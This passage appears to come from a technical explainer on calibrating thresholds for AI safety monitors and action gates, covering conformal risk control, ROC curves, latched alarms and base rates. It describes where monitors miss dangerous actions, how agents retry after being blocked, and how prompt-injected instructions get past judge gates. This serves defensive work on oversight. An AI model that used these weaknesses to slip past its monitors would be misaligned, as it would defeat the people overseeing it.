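
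The miss rate rises with θ, as it should, but the trigger misses the most dangerous cases at every threshold. A rate that counts all misses equally doesn't show this, so a developer has to compare the scores of severe cases with those of mild ones.

The relation also assumes a fixed set of cases. Blocking can change what an agent proposes next, as it did in the five attacks that succeeded only with Ray's gate in place. So a lower threshold could in principle lead to more harm over a whole run, even though it can't cause more misses on any fixed list of proposals.

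### Scores that fall on unfamiliar or ambiguous inputs

The curve h(2 − h) is artificial, but image classifiers show a similar reversal. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. One minus the confidence is a natural danger score, because there is more reason to hand control to a fallback when the classifier is less certain. Designers hope that inputs unlike anything in the training data will make the classifier uncertain.

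Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common type of network almost always becomes highly confident far from its training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, meaning it divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each.

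Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number t moves it away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) restates the key step: beyond some value of t, a single one of these linear functions describes the network. The gap between the scores of the top two classes then normally grows in proportion to t. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so it approaches 100% as the gap grows. If the gap is 0.5t, confidence is 62% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. The danger score therefore falls from 0.38 to 0.007 and then to 0.00005 as the input moves further from the training data.

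This result has limits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence can't become arbitrarily high when the inputs are bounded, as an image's pixel values are. Even with bounded inputs, confidence can be far too high. Unfamiliar inputs are also not always dangerous, so a score could fail to track novelty and still track harm.

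Developers can reduce the problem during training. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to have low confidence far from the ordinary training data. They did this by adding training examples from far away and lowering the classifier's confidence on the input near each one where it was highest. Confidence on distant inputs fell considerably, while the error on ordinary test images stayed about the same. The 2023 paper instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class outweighs the original ones as the input moves far from the training data.

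*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found a related weakness in language models, whose uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they had answered wrongly. A model asked "Who won the Open last year?" may answer only about golf, though the question could also refer to tennis. One common method measures uncertainty by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, so a model that answers about golf every time gets a low uncertainty score. Another method uses the probabilities of the words in the answer, which can be high for a generic answer that fits several readings. Asking the model to state its own uncertainty worked better for some models.

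An assistant with two contacts called Sam could fail in the same way when its user writes "pay Sam back". A gate that consults the user whenever uncertainty reaches θ may not trigger, and the assistant may pay the wrong Sam. The study covered question answering, not payments, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. But it shows that an uncertainty score can rank two kinds of problem in the wrong order for a gate meant mainly to catch ambiguity.

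### When a single threshold is the best test

Most real scores are not an exact function of the hazard. Two equally dangerous emails can get different scores, and a safe one can score higher than both. The relation that matters then involves the likelihood ratio,

L(s) = p(s | dangerous) / p(s | safe),

which measures how much more often a score occurs among dangerous cases than among safe ones.

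*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, presents the Neyman–Pearson lemma. According to this classical result, among all rules that keep the false-alarm rate within a given limit, the one with the highest hit rate fires when the likelihood ratio L(s) reaches some cut-off.

Firing at a score s adds hits in proportion to p(s | dangerous) and false alarms in proportion to p(s | safe), so the hits gained per false alarm are proportional to the ratio of the two, L(s). When false alarms are limited, the best strategy is to start with the scores where L is highest and work down until the limit is reached. Any other selection could gain hits by swapping a score with a low ratio for one with a higher ratio. If L(s) rises with s, the scores with the highest ratios are the highest scores, so a single threshold on s is the best possible test.

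When L(s) doesn't rise throughout, a single threshold can be much worse than the best test. Suppose a judge gives very low scores to attachments it can't decode, and that people who leak data often use such attachments. Invented figures might look like this:

| Score | Share of dangerous emails | Share of safe emails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Middle | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |
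| Low | 30% | 10% | 3 |

A threshold that blocks only high scores catches 60% of dangerous emails, with 20% false alarms. To catch the low-scoring ones as well, a single threshold has to block every email. A rule that blocks both high and low scores is just as deterministic and catches 90%, with 30% false alarms. The score here contains useful information that a single threshold does not use, whereas the score h(2 − h) is the same for very different hazards.

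The ROC curve can reveal such a problem. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that the curve is concave, meaning that it bows outwards without a dent, exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, proved that if the curve is concave, thresholds on the score are optimal. They also gave a procedure for constructing the best curve from a dented one without knowing the distributions of the scores. In the email example, each band of scores forms a straight segment of the curve with a slope equal to the band's likelihood ratio. Ordering the segments from steepest to flattest gives the best curve.

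Another way to remove a dent is to choose between two thresholds at random. In the example, a gate could block everything one time in eight and only high scores otherwise. It would have the same 30% false alarm rate as the rule that blocks high and low scores, but would catch 65% of dangerous emails instead of 90%. The dent would be gone, but the gate would still not use most of the information in the low scores.

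Dents are common in practice. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, complain that everybody writes that ROC curves should be concave but uses curves that aren't. They propose classifying cases by a likelihood ratio estimated from the data. However, curves from small samples usually have dents due to chance. A developer with only 50 dangerous emails should look for a reason for a dent, such as the undecodable attachments, before designing a gate around it.

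### What no rule can improve

Ray's Theorem 2 applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the best tradeoff a gate can achieve between false alarms and misses. Let I be everything the gate can use when it decides on a proposed action. Ray defines roc_I(β) as the lowest false-alarm rate of any rule, including randomized rules, that uses only I and has a miss rate of at most β. By the theorem, a test on the likelihood ratio of I achieves this rate. If the likelihood ratio rises with a score, a threshold on that score is enough.

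The theorem also covers additional information. If I′ includes everything in I, then the best possible rule does at least as well with I′ as with I, because it can ignore the extra part. This means roc_I′(β) is never higher than roc_I(β). A real judge can do worse with I′ if it uses the extra information badly.

Ray tested whether telling a judge the source of an instruction helps it rank proposed actions, using 123 pairs. The two actions in each pair had the same tool call and text, but one instruction came from the trusted user and the other came from untrusted tool output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge given only the action would have to score both the same, and because ties counted as half correct, its accuracy would be 50%. When the prompt included the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) ranked 96.7% of pairs correctly. A judge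 with 3 billion managed 56.1%, and one with half a billion tied every pair. Information about the source made better gates possible, but it improved accuracy much only for the largest of the three judges.

Theorem 2 covers a single decision and assumes that the gate doesn't affect which actions it evaluates. For longer runs, Ray gives a small model of an agent that tries again after a block. The agent's first proposal scores high 40% of the time and low otherwise. Violations make up 80% of high-scoring first proposals and 20% of low-scoring ones. The run ends if the gate allows the first proposal. Otherwise, the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores low. It is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high score, but only 2% of the time after a blocked low score.

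A gate that blocks only high scores lets a violation through in 36% of runs. Low-scoring first proposals account for 12 percentage points and retries for the other 24. If at most 5% of runs may contain a violation, the best gate with fixed thresholds blocks an average of 1.14 harmless proposals per run, while the best gate that stores the first score blocks 0.55. The right decision for a given low score depends on what came before it, which a rule based only on the current score can't take into account.

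### Latches and two-level thresholds

The simplest kind of memory is a latch, which keeps the alarm on after the first crossing. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a latched alarm that checks a language model's output while the model is still writing. Their signal measures safety, so the alarm turns on when it falls below a limit. With the scale reversed so that a high score means danger, the alarm is on at step t when

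max(s₁, …, s_t) ≥ θ.

The maximum score can't fall as the output gets longer, so the alarm never turns off by itself. Over the whole output, a latched alarm can only have fewer misses and more false alarms than one that uses only the latest score. Suppose that each step of a dangerous output has a 30% chance of crossing θ, each step of a safe one has a 1% chance, and the steps are independent. Over ten steps, the latched alarm misses 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of dangerous outputs and fires on 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of safe ones. Over a hundred steps, it fires on 63% of safe ones. Scores for neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real increase is smaller, but the error rate per step is still a poor guide to the rate per output. Schirmer and colleagues therefore count both kinds of error over whole sequences.

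They tried the alarm on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, using a separate model to score each step. When the alarm caught a wrong solution, it typically did so about halfway through. The quality of the score mattered a great deal, because a latch can't help if the score never rises on a dangerous output. With the false-alarm target at about 30%, the alarm caught more than 90% of wrong solutions by a small model, Mistral-7B, when it used the separate model's scores, but about half when it used Mistral's own word probabilities.

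A permanent latch is unsuitable for a robot that should return to normal operation once the danger has passed. A single threshold without a latch makes control switch back and forth when the score hovers around θ. Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The trigger turns on when the score reaches the upper threshold and turns off only when it falls below the lower threshold. The table compares the three designs on the same invented scores, with the upper threshold at 0.8 and the lower at 0.6.

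| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Single threshold | off | on | off | on | off | off | off |
| Two levels | off | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| Latch | off | on | on | on | on | on | on |

The single threshold switches control four times and the two-level trigger twice. The two-level trigger is always on when the score is at least 0.8 and always off when it is below 0.6, so for the same scores it catches every dangerous step that a single threshold of 0.8 would catch and raises no false alarm that a single threshold of 0.6 would avoid. Widening the gap between the levels reduces switching but keeps the fallback in control longer than necessary.

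Memory also means that a higher score can get a weaker response. The two-level trigger is off at step 1 with a score of 0.78 and on at step 6 with a score of 0.65. CENTRY's Theorem 4 doesn't apply here because it covers only policies that depend on the current rating alone, but a similar guarantee holds when whole histories are compared. If the scores in one run are at least as high at every step as those in another, the trigger is on in the first run at every step where it is on in the second.

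### Firing when any signal fires

A latch takes the maximum of one score over time. A trigger can also take the maximum of several scores at the same moment. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the harm in a text by the highest of 13 scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, which rates the text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm, such as harassment and violence. A text therefore counts as safe only if it scores low in every category. If a trigger uses this maximum as its score, it fires when any category reaches θ.

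The maximum of the category scores never falls when one of them rises, so the combined trigger remains monotone. An average would also be monotone, but it could stay low even when one category's score indicates a serious problem. If one category scored 0.91 and the other twelve scored 0, the average would be only 0.07. A single θ is suitable only if scores are comparable across categories. If 0.5 means a serious threat in one category and a mild insult in another, each category needs its own threshold.

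Adding a signal to a trigger of this kind can never increase misses or reduce false alarms. Ray gives limits on both effects. A dangerous action gets through only if every relevant judge misses it, so the combined miss rate is at most that of the best relevant judge. The combined false-alarm rate is at least that of the worst judge and at most the sum of all the judges' rates. If two judges each have a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the combined miss rate is between 0% and 10%, and the combined false-alarm rate is between 10% and 20%. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are 1% and 19%. If they always make the same mistakes, both rates stay at 10%.

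False alarms can add up quickly when any one of many signals can set off the trigger. Thirteen independent signals, each with a 2% false alarm rate, would together fire on 23% of safe texts. Requiring all the signals to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code works this way, blocking an action only if both stages flag it.

Neither way of combining signals is necessarily the best. The best test uses the likelihood ratio of all the scores together, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose two judges, each with a threshold of 0.5, both give an email 0.45. Neither fires, but if safe emails almost never get two scores that high at once, the pair may be stronger evidence of danger than a single score of 0.6. To use that evidence, a developer needs enough labelled examples to estimate how often the scores occur together, and the number required grows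 quickly with each added signal.

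## How the threshold is calibrated

A developer who wants a gate to miss at most 5% of dangerous actions must choose the threshold θ to match. The obvious method, keeping the highest threshold that misses no more than 5% of a set of labelled dangerous actions, is slightly too optimistic because the developer has picked θ to suit those examples. With 20 examples, this method allows one miss, and the expected miss rate on the next dangerous action is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

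Conformal risk control removes the optimism by slightly changing the count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that the corrected rule keeps the expected error within the target for any judge and any number of examples.

### The calibration rule

For a gate, the rule has four steps:

1. Collect n dangerous cases that the judge did not see in training.
2. Have the judge score all of them.
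3. For each candidate θ, count the misses M(θ), meaning the cases that score below θ.
4. Choose the largest θ for which (M(θ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerated miss rate. If no θ qualifies, block everything.

The added 1 stands for the next dangerous case, which nobody has seen yet. The rule counts it as a miss in advance.

With n = 99 emails containing private data and ε = 0.05, M(θ) + 1 can be at most 5, so the rule permits up to four misses. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.19, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.41, the developer sets θ at 0.41. Four emails score below it and are missed, and the fifth sets off the trigger because a score equal to θ counts as a crossing. Any higher θ would miss at least five.

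A hundredth email with private data arrives. If it is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The gate misses it only if it scores below 0.41, which puts it among the five lowest. The chance of that is 5/100, which is the target, and ties between scores can only lower it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any loss that is at most B and never rises as the rule becomes more cautious, such as the share of private details that a filter leaves in an email. The condition becomes (total loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. In the proof, they consider a developer who also knows the next case and picks the least cautious θ′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most ε. Each case is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss at θ′ is at most ε. The real rule counts the unseen case's loss as B, so its θ is at least as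 cautious as θ′. Because the loss never rises with caution, the expected loss at θ is also at most ε.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the judge is, but a bad judge causes more false alarms. If a judge scored emails at random, the θ that catches 95% of the dangerous ones would also block 95% of the safe ones.

The guarantee has two weaknesses even when exchangeability holds. It limits the miss rate across all dangerous cases, not within each type. If 10 in 100 dangerous cases concern medical details, the gate could miss half of those, catch all the others, and still have a 5% miss rate. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Two harmless emails wrongly labelled as dangerous would probably score low and use up two of the four permitted misses.

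### The smallest usable sample

Even if the judge misses no dangerous cases in calibration, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, where n is the number of dangerous cases, so n must be at least 1/ε − 1. For ε = 0.05, that is 19 cases. With 18, 1/(n + 1) is 1/19, or about 5.3%, which exceeds ε, so the rule blocks everything.

With exactly 19 cases, the rule permits no misses, so θ equals the lowest score of any dangerous case. If the judge scored one unusual dangerous email at 0.02, the gate would block almost all traffic. With a larger sample, the rule permits a few such misses.

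Ray ran into this minimum when calibrating the 23 judges on the 132 instructions from the earlier comparison. Ray split the instructions into halves 500 times, set θ on one half and tested it on the other. At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

The small number of dangerous examples fully explains that result. Only 35 of the instructions were attackers' goals, so each half had 17 or 18, just short of the 19 needed. Ray gives the same explanation. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything, so the 5% result is not evidence of how well the judges work.

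At a 10% target, 17 or 18 calibration cases are enough only if none of them is missed, since one miss would give at least 2/19, or 10.5%. With a threshold set this way, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, blocked 78% of the safe instructions (interval 66% to 90%) and missed about 1% of the dangerous ones. If no scores had tied, the expected miss rate would be between 5% and 6%. The judges answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so several dangerous instructions probably tied at the lowest score and were all caught. Many safe instructions scored at least as high, so the gate blocked them too.

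At a looser target of 20%, Gemma's measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper limit on it was 26.4%, so the test still couldn't confirm that the gate met its target. Ray tried four targets on each of the 23 judges, for a total of 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them. The upper limit on the miss rate was within the target in only 26. In the other 42, the measured rate met the target but the upper limit exceeded it.

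A second set of 60 labelled tool calls shows how much the judge matters once the sample is large enough. At a 10% target, a Qwen2.5 judge with 0.5 billion parameters still blocked every safe call, while the 3-billion version blocked 58% of them and the 7-billion version blocked 3%. At a 5% target, all three judges blocked every call again.

### An average guarantee and a confident one

The 5% miss rate in conformal risk control is an average over both the calibration sample and the next case. A developer who draws 99 unusually easy examples will set θ too high, and the gate's miss rate will stay above 5% for as long as it runs. For n = 99, the true miss rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of draws and 8% in about 9% of draws.

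In one of the original experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a target of 10% missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits therefore exceeded 10%, although some of the variation is noise from the 781 test images.

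*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter rule. For each θ, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate, then chooses the largest θ whose bound is at most ε. If the bound has 95% confidence, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a θ with a true miss rate above ε.

For a loss that is either 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true miss rate were 5%, then 99 dangerous cases would produce at most one miss 3.9% of the time and at most two misses 12.2% of the time. Only the first probability is below 5%, so the rule permits one miss instead of four. In the email example, this lowers θ from 0.41 to 0.19 and the average miss rate to 2%, but the gate also blocks every safe email that scores between 0.19 and 0.41.

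The choice of bound also affects how many dangerous cases a developer needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the measured miss rate, where n is the number of dangerous cases and 1 − δ is the confidence. At n = 99 and 95% confidence, it adds 12 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 5% target. To meet that target, a developer using this bound would need about 600 dangerous cases with no misses, compared with 59 under the exact bound.

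| Tolerated miss rate | Cases needed, on average | Cases needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimums that assume the judge misses nothing in calibration. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the confident version when a single violation would be serious and the developer has enough data. The average version makes more sense for a company that recalibrates often or runs many separately calibrated gates, because good and bad draws then balance out. A developer who calibrates one gate and runs it for a year has only one draw, so nothing offsets a bad one.

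### Single steps and whole tasks

An agent that takes 50 steps has 50 chances to get a dangerous step past the gate. If every step were dangerous and the gate missed each one independently 5% of the time, at least one would get through in 92% of tasks.

Ray's Theorem 4 limits missed violations over a whole task by dividing the allowed miss rate among its steps. If at most a share δ of tasks may contain a missed violation and a task has H steps, the developer calibrates each step to a miss rate of δ/H. The chance of at least one miss in a task is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it stays within δ even if misses tend to occur together. For δ = 0.05 and H = 50, the target per step is 0.001, and the calibration sample must contain at least 999 dangerous steps.

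In a simulation with 20-step tasks and artificial scores, Ray found that targets of 5% and 10% gave unsafe tasks in 4.9% and 9.5% of runs. In practice, the rule can be far more cautious than the target requires, because the proof allows for every step being dangerous. If only one step in 100 is dangerous, a 50-step task with a miss rate of 0.1% per dangerous step has an expected 50 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0005 missed violations, a hundredth of the budget. A developer who could be sure of that frequency could tolerate a miss rate of 10% per dangerous step, which needs only 9 dangerous cases for calibration, but an attacker can change the frequency.

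Ray also describes a version that treats the whole task as one case. The task's score is the lowest score among its dangerous steps, and the loss is 1 if that score is below θ and 0 otherwise. Raising θ never lowers this loss, so the ordinary calibration rule applies, and 19 tasks are enough for a 5% target however many steps each has.

This version needs recordings of whole tasks with every step labeled, and the tasks must be exchangeable with future ones. The whole-task rule limits the percentage of all tasks that are unsafe, whereas Theorem 4 limits the percentage of dangerous steps that are missed. If none of the 19 tasks in the sample contains a dangerous step, every θ has zero loss, and the rule lets the developer switch the gate off. This is consistent with the rule's guarantee, since tasks of this kind are rarely dangerous, but it would be a poor basis for a gate meant to stop rare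 attacks. Calibrating only on tasks that contain a dangerous step avoids the problem.

Both versions have a problem when agents react to being blocked. A recording made without the gate doesn't show what the agent would have tried after a block, so tasks run with the gate may not be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

### Losses that rise and fall

The miss rate can only rise with θ, but developers may want to limit quantities that can rise or fall as θ increases. One is the share of dangerous actions among those that the gate allows. Raising θ lets more actions through, which lowers the share if few of them are dangerous and raises it if many are. Another is the total harm over a run in which the agent retries after a block. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) faces the same difficulty when it calibrates how cautiously an agent chooses its actions, because a more cautious setting may not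 reduce the expected loss.

The ordinary rule, which takes the first setting that passes calibration, can fail badly when losses are non-monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave an example, and Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked out how it depends on the amount of data. Suppose 100 settings each cause a loss in 30% of cases, independently of one another, and a final setting causes none. The target is 10%, and the developer has 20 calibration cases. Each bad setting has a 0.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 54%, so the expected loss is 0.54 × 30%, or about 16%. With 1,000 bad settings, the expected loss is practically 30%. With 100 calibration cases and 100 bad settings, the chance that any bad setting passes drops below one in 10,000.

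A simple fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone, so the ordinary guarantee applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone. Otherwise, a single range of high-loss settings near the cautious end would rule out every less cautious setting.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the problem as one of testing many hypotheses:

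1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, suppose that its true loss exceeds ε, and calculate how likely a result as good as the observed one would then be. This probability is the p-value.
3. Keep the thresholds with p-values small enough to rule out that supposition, after correcting for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because each additional test gives a bad threshold another chance to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass as 1 − (1 − δ)^N for N independent tests of thresholds that are all bad. With 100 tests at δ = 0.05, the chance is 99.4%.

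The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so with δ = 0.05 and 100 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.0005. For a 0-or-1 loss and a 5% target, this takes at least 149 cases. Fixed-sequence testing usually needs fewer. The developer puts the thresholds in order, normally from the most cautious to the least, tests each at the full 0.05 and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The developer must fix the order without looking at the calibration data.

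With 95% confidence, every threshold that passes the test meets the target. The developer can therefore choose the one with the fewest false alarms, even using the same data. Sometimes none passes, and the developer has no certified threshold.

Two papers from 2026 keep closer to the original rule and its guarantee on average. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, if the developer chooses among m settings using n independent cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

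D(m, n) = B√(ln(2m)/2n) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

The most cautious setting must have an expected loss within the target. For 100 settings and B = 1, the excess over the target is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 with 10,000. A developer with 10,000 cases can therefore guarantee 5% by aiming for 3.2%, provided that the most cautious setting meets 3.2%. With 1,000 cases, the 5.6-point correction is larger than the 5% target. Using 200 settings instead of 100 raises the limit at 10,000 cases only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for the ordinary rule, no bound can in general shrink faster than √(ln m / n), where m is the number of settings and n is the number of cases.

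Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, looks instead at how much the result depends on any single case. If adding or removing one case changes the expected loss by at most β in his sense, the developer can aim for ε − β and still guarantee ε. His main example is a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, with a limit on the share of wrong answers among those it gives. Here

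β = 2 max(ε, 1 − ε) E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the furthest that the threshold moves in the ranked list of cases when one case drops out. For ε = 0.05, n = 999 and an average K of 3, β is about 0.6 percentage points. K is small when the confidence scores rank the cases well, because the error rate then passes the target cleanly. If the error rate hovers near the target over a long stretch of the list, one case can move the threshold a long way. The developer has to estimate K from the data, so the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

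For small targets, *Learn then Test* still needs fewer cases. It can certify a threshold for a 5% target from 100 candidates with as few as 149 cases, while the bound from Aldirawi and colleagues needs about 1,270 before it allows any positive target. That bound does not account for how little the loss varies when errors are rare, but their paper also develops tighter versions that do.

### Calibrating an alarm on text as it appears

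Schirmer and colleagues used both the average rule and the confident rule to calibrate the latched alarm described earlier. As before, s is one minus their safety score. They mainly calibrated false alarms, which reverses the search. The developer collects n safe outputs, counts the number F that set off the alarm at any step, and takes the lowest θ with (F + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The team tested this on three kinds of text:

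| Data | What the alarm watches | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to rate each step |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which people try to provoke harmful answers | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, after each turn |
| FineHarm | Single answers to harmful and harmless prompts | A small Qwen model trained to detect harm token by token |

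In the mathematics test, an answer counts as "unsafe" if it is wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each final answer with the reference solution. By this measure, Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%.

On all three, the average rule kept the false-alarm rate within its target on average, and the other rule did so with the stated confidence. The share of unsafe outputs that set off the alarm, called power, was close to 100% on FineHarm but below 80% on the red-teaming conversations, a difference that the false-alarm guarantee does not reveal. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this difference to the scores, because the FineHarm model had been trained on exactly this task and Llama Guard had not.

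The same thing happened with the weaker signal mentioned earlier, Mistral's own word probabilities, for which the team used the least likely token in each step. Calibration had adjusted θ to suit the weaker score, so false alarms stayed near their target and the weakness only led to more misses.

The confident rule caught fewer wrong solutions than the average rule, as its more cautious limit on false alarms would suggest. Schirmer and colleagues also compared both rules with e-valuator, a more complicated method that trains a separate statistical model for each step and adds up the evidence. One version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The e-valuators tended to catch more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds did, but caught them much later.

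The team measured delay only on unsafe outputs that the alarm caught, so the simple thresholds may look faster partly because the cases they missed were left out. An alarm that catches obvious errors and misses subtle ones can look fast for that reason alone.

In an appendix, the team calibrated the threshold to limit the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. The miss rate stayed within its target, but at strict targets the false-alarm rate was high, and higher for Claude than for Mistral. Calibration guarantees a limit on one error rate, and the judge's ROC curve then determines the other.

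### Starting from a false-alarm budget

The developer of a classifier that checks a chatbot's answers usually has many safe examples but few dangerous ones, so it is practical to start from how many false alarms users will tolerate. The developer runs the classifier on a sample of real traffic without blocking any answers, then sets θ from the highest scores.

If the budget is 0.1% and the sample contains 9,999 safe answers, the rule (F + 1)/10,000 ≤ 0.001 permits nine false alarms, so the developer puts θ just above the tenth-highest score. Reviewers can check this by reading only the highest-scoring answers, because nearly all of the traffic is safe and the number of false alarms can't exceed the number of alarms.

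This θ also determines the miss rate, which the developer has to measure separately on dangerous examples. Anthropic had far fewer of these for Claude Code than ordinary tool calls, so its miss rate is less certain than its false-alarm rate. At the gate's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 250 tool calls a day would have about one blocked needlessly each day.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens when the classifier fires. Schirmer and colleagues mention stopping the output, passing it to a stronger checker, or asking a person to review it. If a false alarm stops the output, the user loses the answer, so even a 1% rate would be annoying. A second check takes only some computing time, so the first stage in Claude Code can raise many more false alarms than the gate as a whole.

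### Why most alarms for rare harms are false

As the email example showed, fewer alarms are real when dangerous cases are rarer. If a share π of answers is dangerous, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α],

where β is the miss rate and α the false-alarm rate. When π is much smaller than α, the second term in the denominator dominates.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000, or 100 a day, is dangerous. A classifier with a 10% miss rate catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 safe answers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower.

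The same θ can suit one intervention and not another. Withholding 10,000 safe answers out of 10 million may be acceptable, but reporting 10,000 innocent users or asking staff to read every flagged conversation probably isn't. A second classifier helps if its errors differ from the first one's. If it confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, and a few people could review them in a day. If both classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry homework, far more false alarms will remain.

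The rarity of dangerous answers also makes it hard to collect cases for calibration. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 10 million answers to find the 99 cases that a 1% miss target requires. Developers can write dangerous examples themselves or hire people to provoke dangerous answers, but the guarantee then applies to real attacks only if these examples are exchangeable with them.

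## Random measurement error, delay and safety margins

Labelled cases are one way to set a threshold. If the hazard is a quantity with a known limit, and engineers know how far their instrument strays from it, they can calculate θ instead. The simplest model of a reading is

s = h + e,

where h is the hazard and e is the error.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a delivery robot's motor must stay below 100 °C. No sensor fits inside the windings, so software estimates their temperature from the current and the casing temperature. The estimation error follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 4 °C.

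Suppose the engineer sets θ at 100 °C, the dangerous limit. When the motor is at exactly 100 °C, the trigger fires only if the error is zero or positive, which happens half the time. This holds for any error that is equally likely to be low or high, however small. The trigger also misses 16% of readings at 104 °C and 2.3% at 108 °C.

### Calculating the margin

The remedy is a safety margin, which puts θ below the limit L. Its size depends on what the engineer knows about the error.

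If the error never exceeds some bound E in either direction, setting θ = L − E catches every motor at L or above, because its reading will be at least L − E. The trigger never fires for a motor below L − 2E, because the error can't raise its reading to θ. With L = 100 °C and E = 10 °C, θ is 90 °C and every false alarm comes from a motor between 80 and 100 °C.

Gaussian errors have no bound, so the engineer has to accept some miss rate ε at the limit. The trigger stays silent at h = L if e < θ − L. For that to happen with probability ε,

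θ = L − z σ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε.

| Miss rate at 100 °C | z | Margin | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 6.6 | 93.4 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.3 | 90.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 12.4 | 87.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 14.9 | 85.1 |

Hotter motors have lower miss rates, so a 0.1% rate at the limit covers every dangerous temperature.

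The low miss rates depend heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, because they concern errors that an engineer rarely sees. Suppose one reading in a hundred comes from a loose connection, and its error has a standard deviation of 20 °C instead of 4 °C. With θ at 87.6 °C, the miss rate at the limit is then about 0.36%, more than three times the target. An engineer who knew only that the mean error is zero and σ is 4 °C would need a margin of 126 °C to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1% for any error distribution, which would put θ at −26 °C and keep the robot from ever moving.

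### Noise averages out and bias does not

Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. Sixteen readings reduce it from 4 °C to 1 °C, so the margin for a 0.1% miss rate shrinks from 12.4 °C to 3.1 °C and the threshold θ can rise to 96.9 °C.

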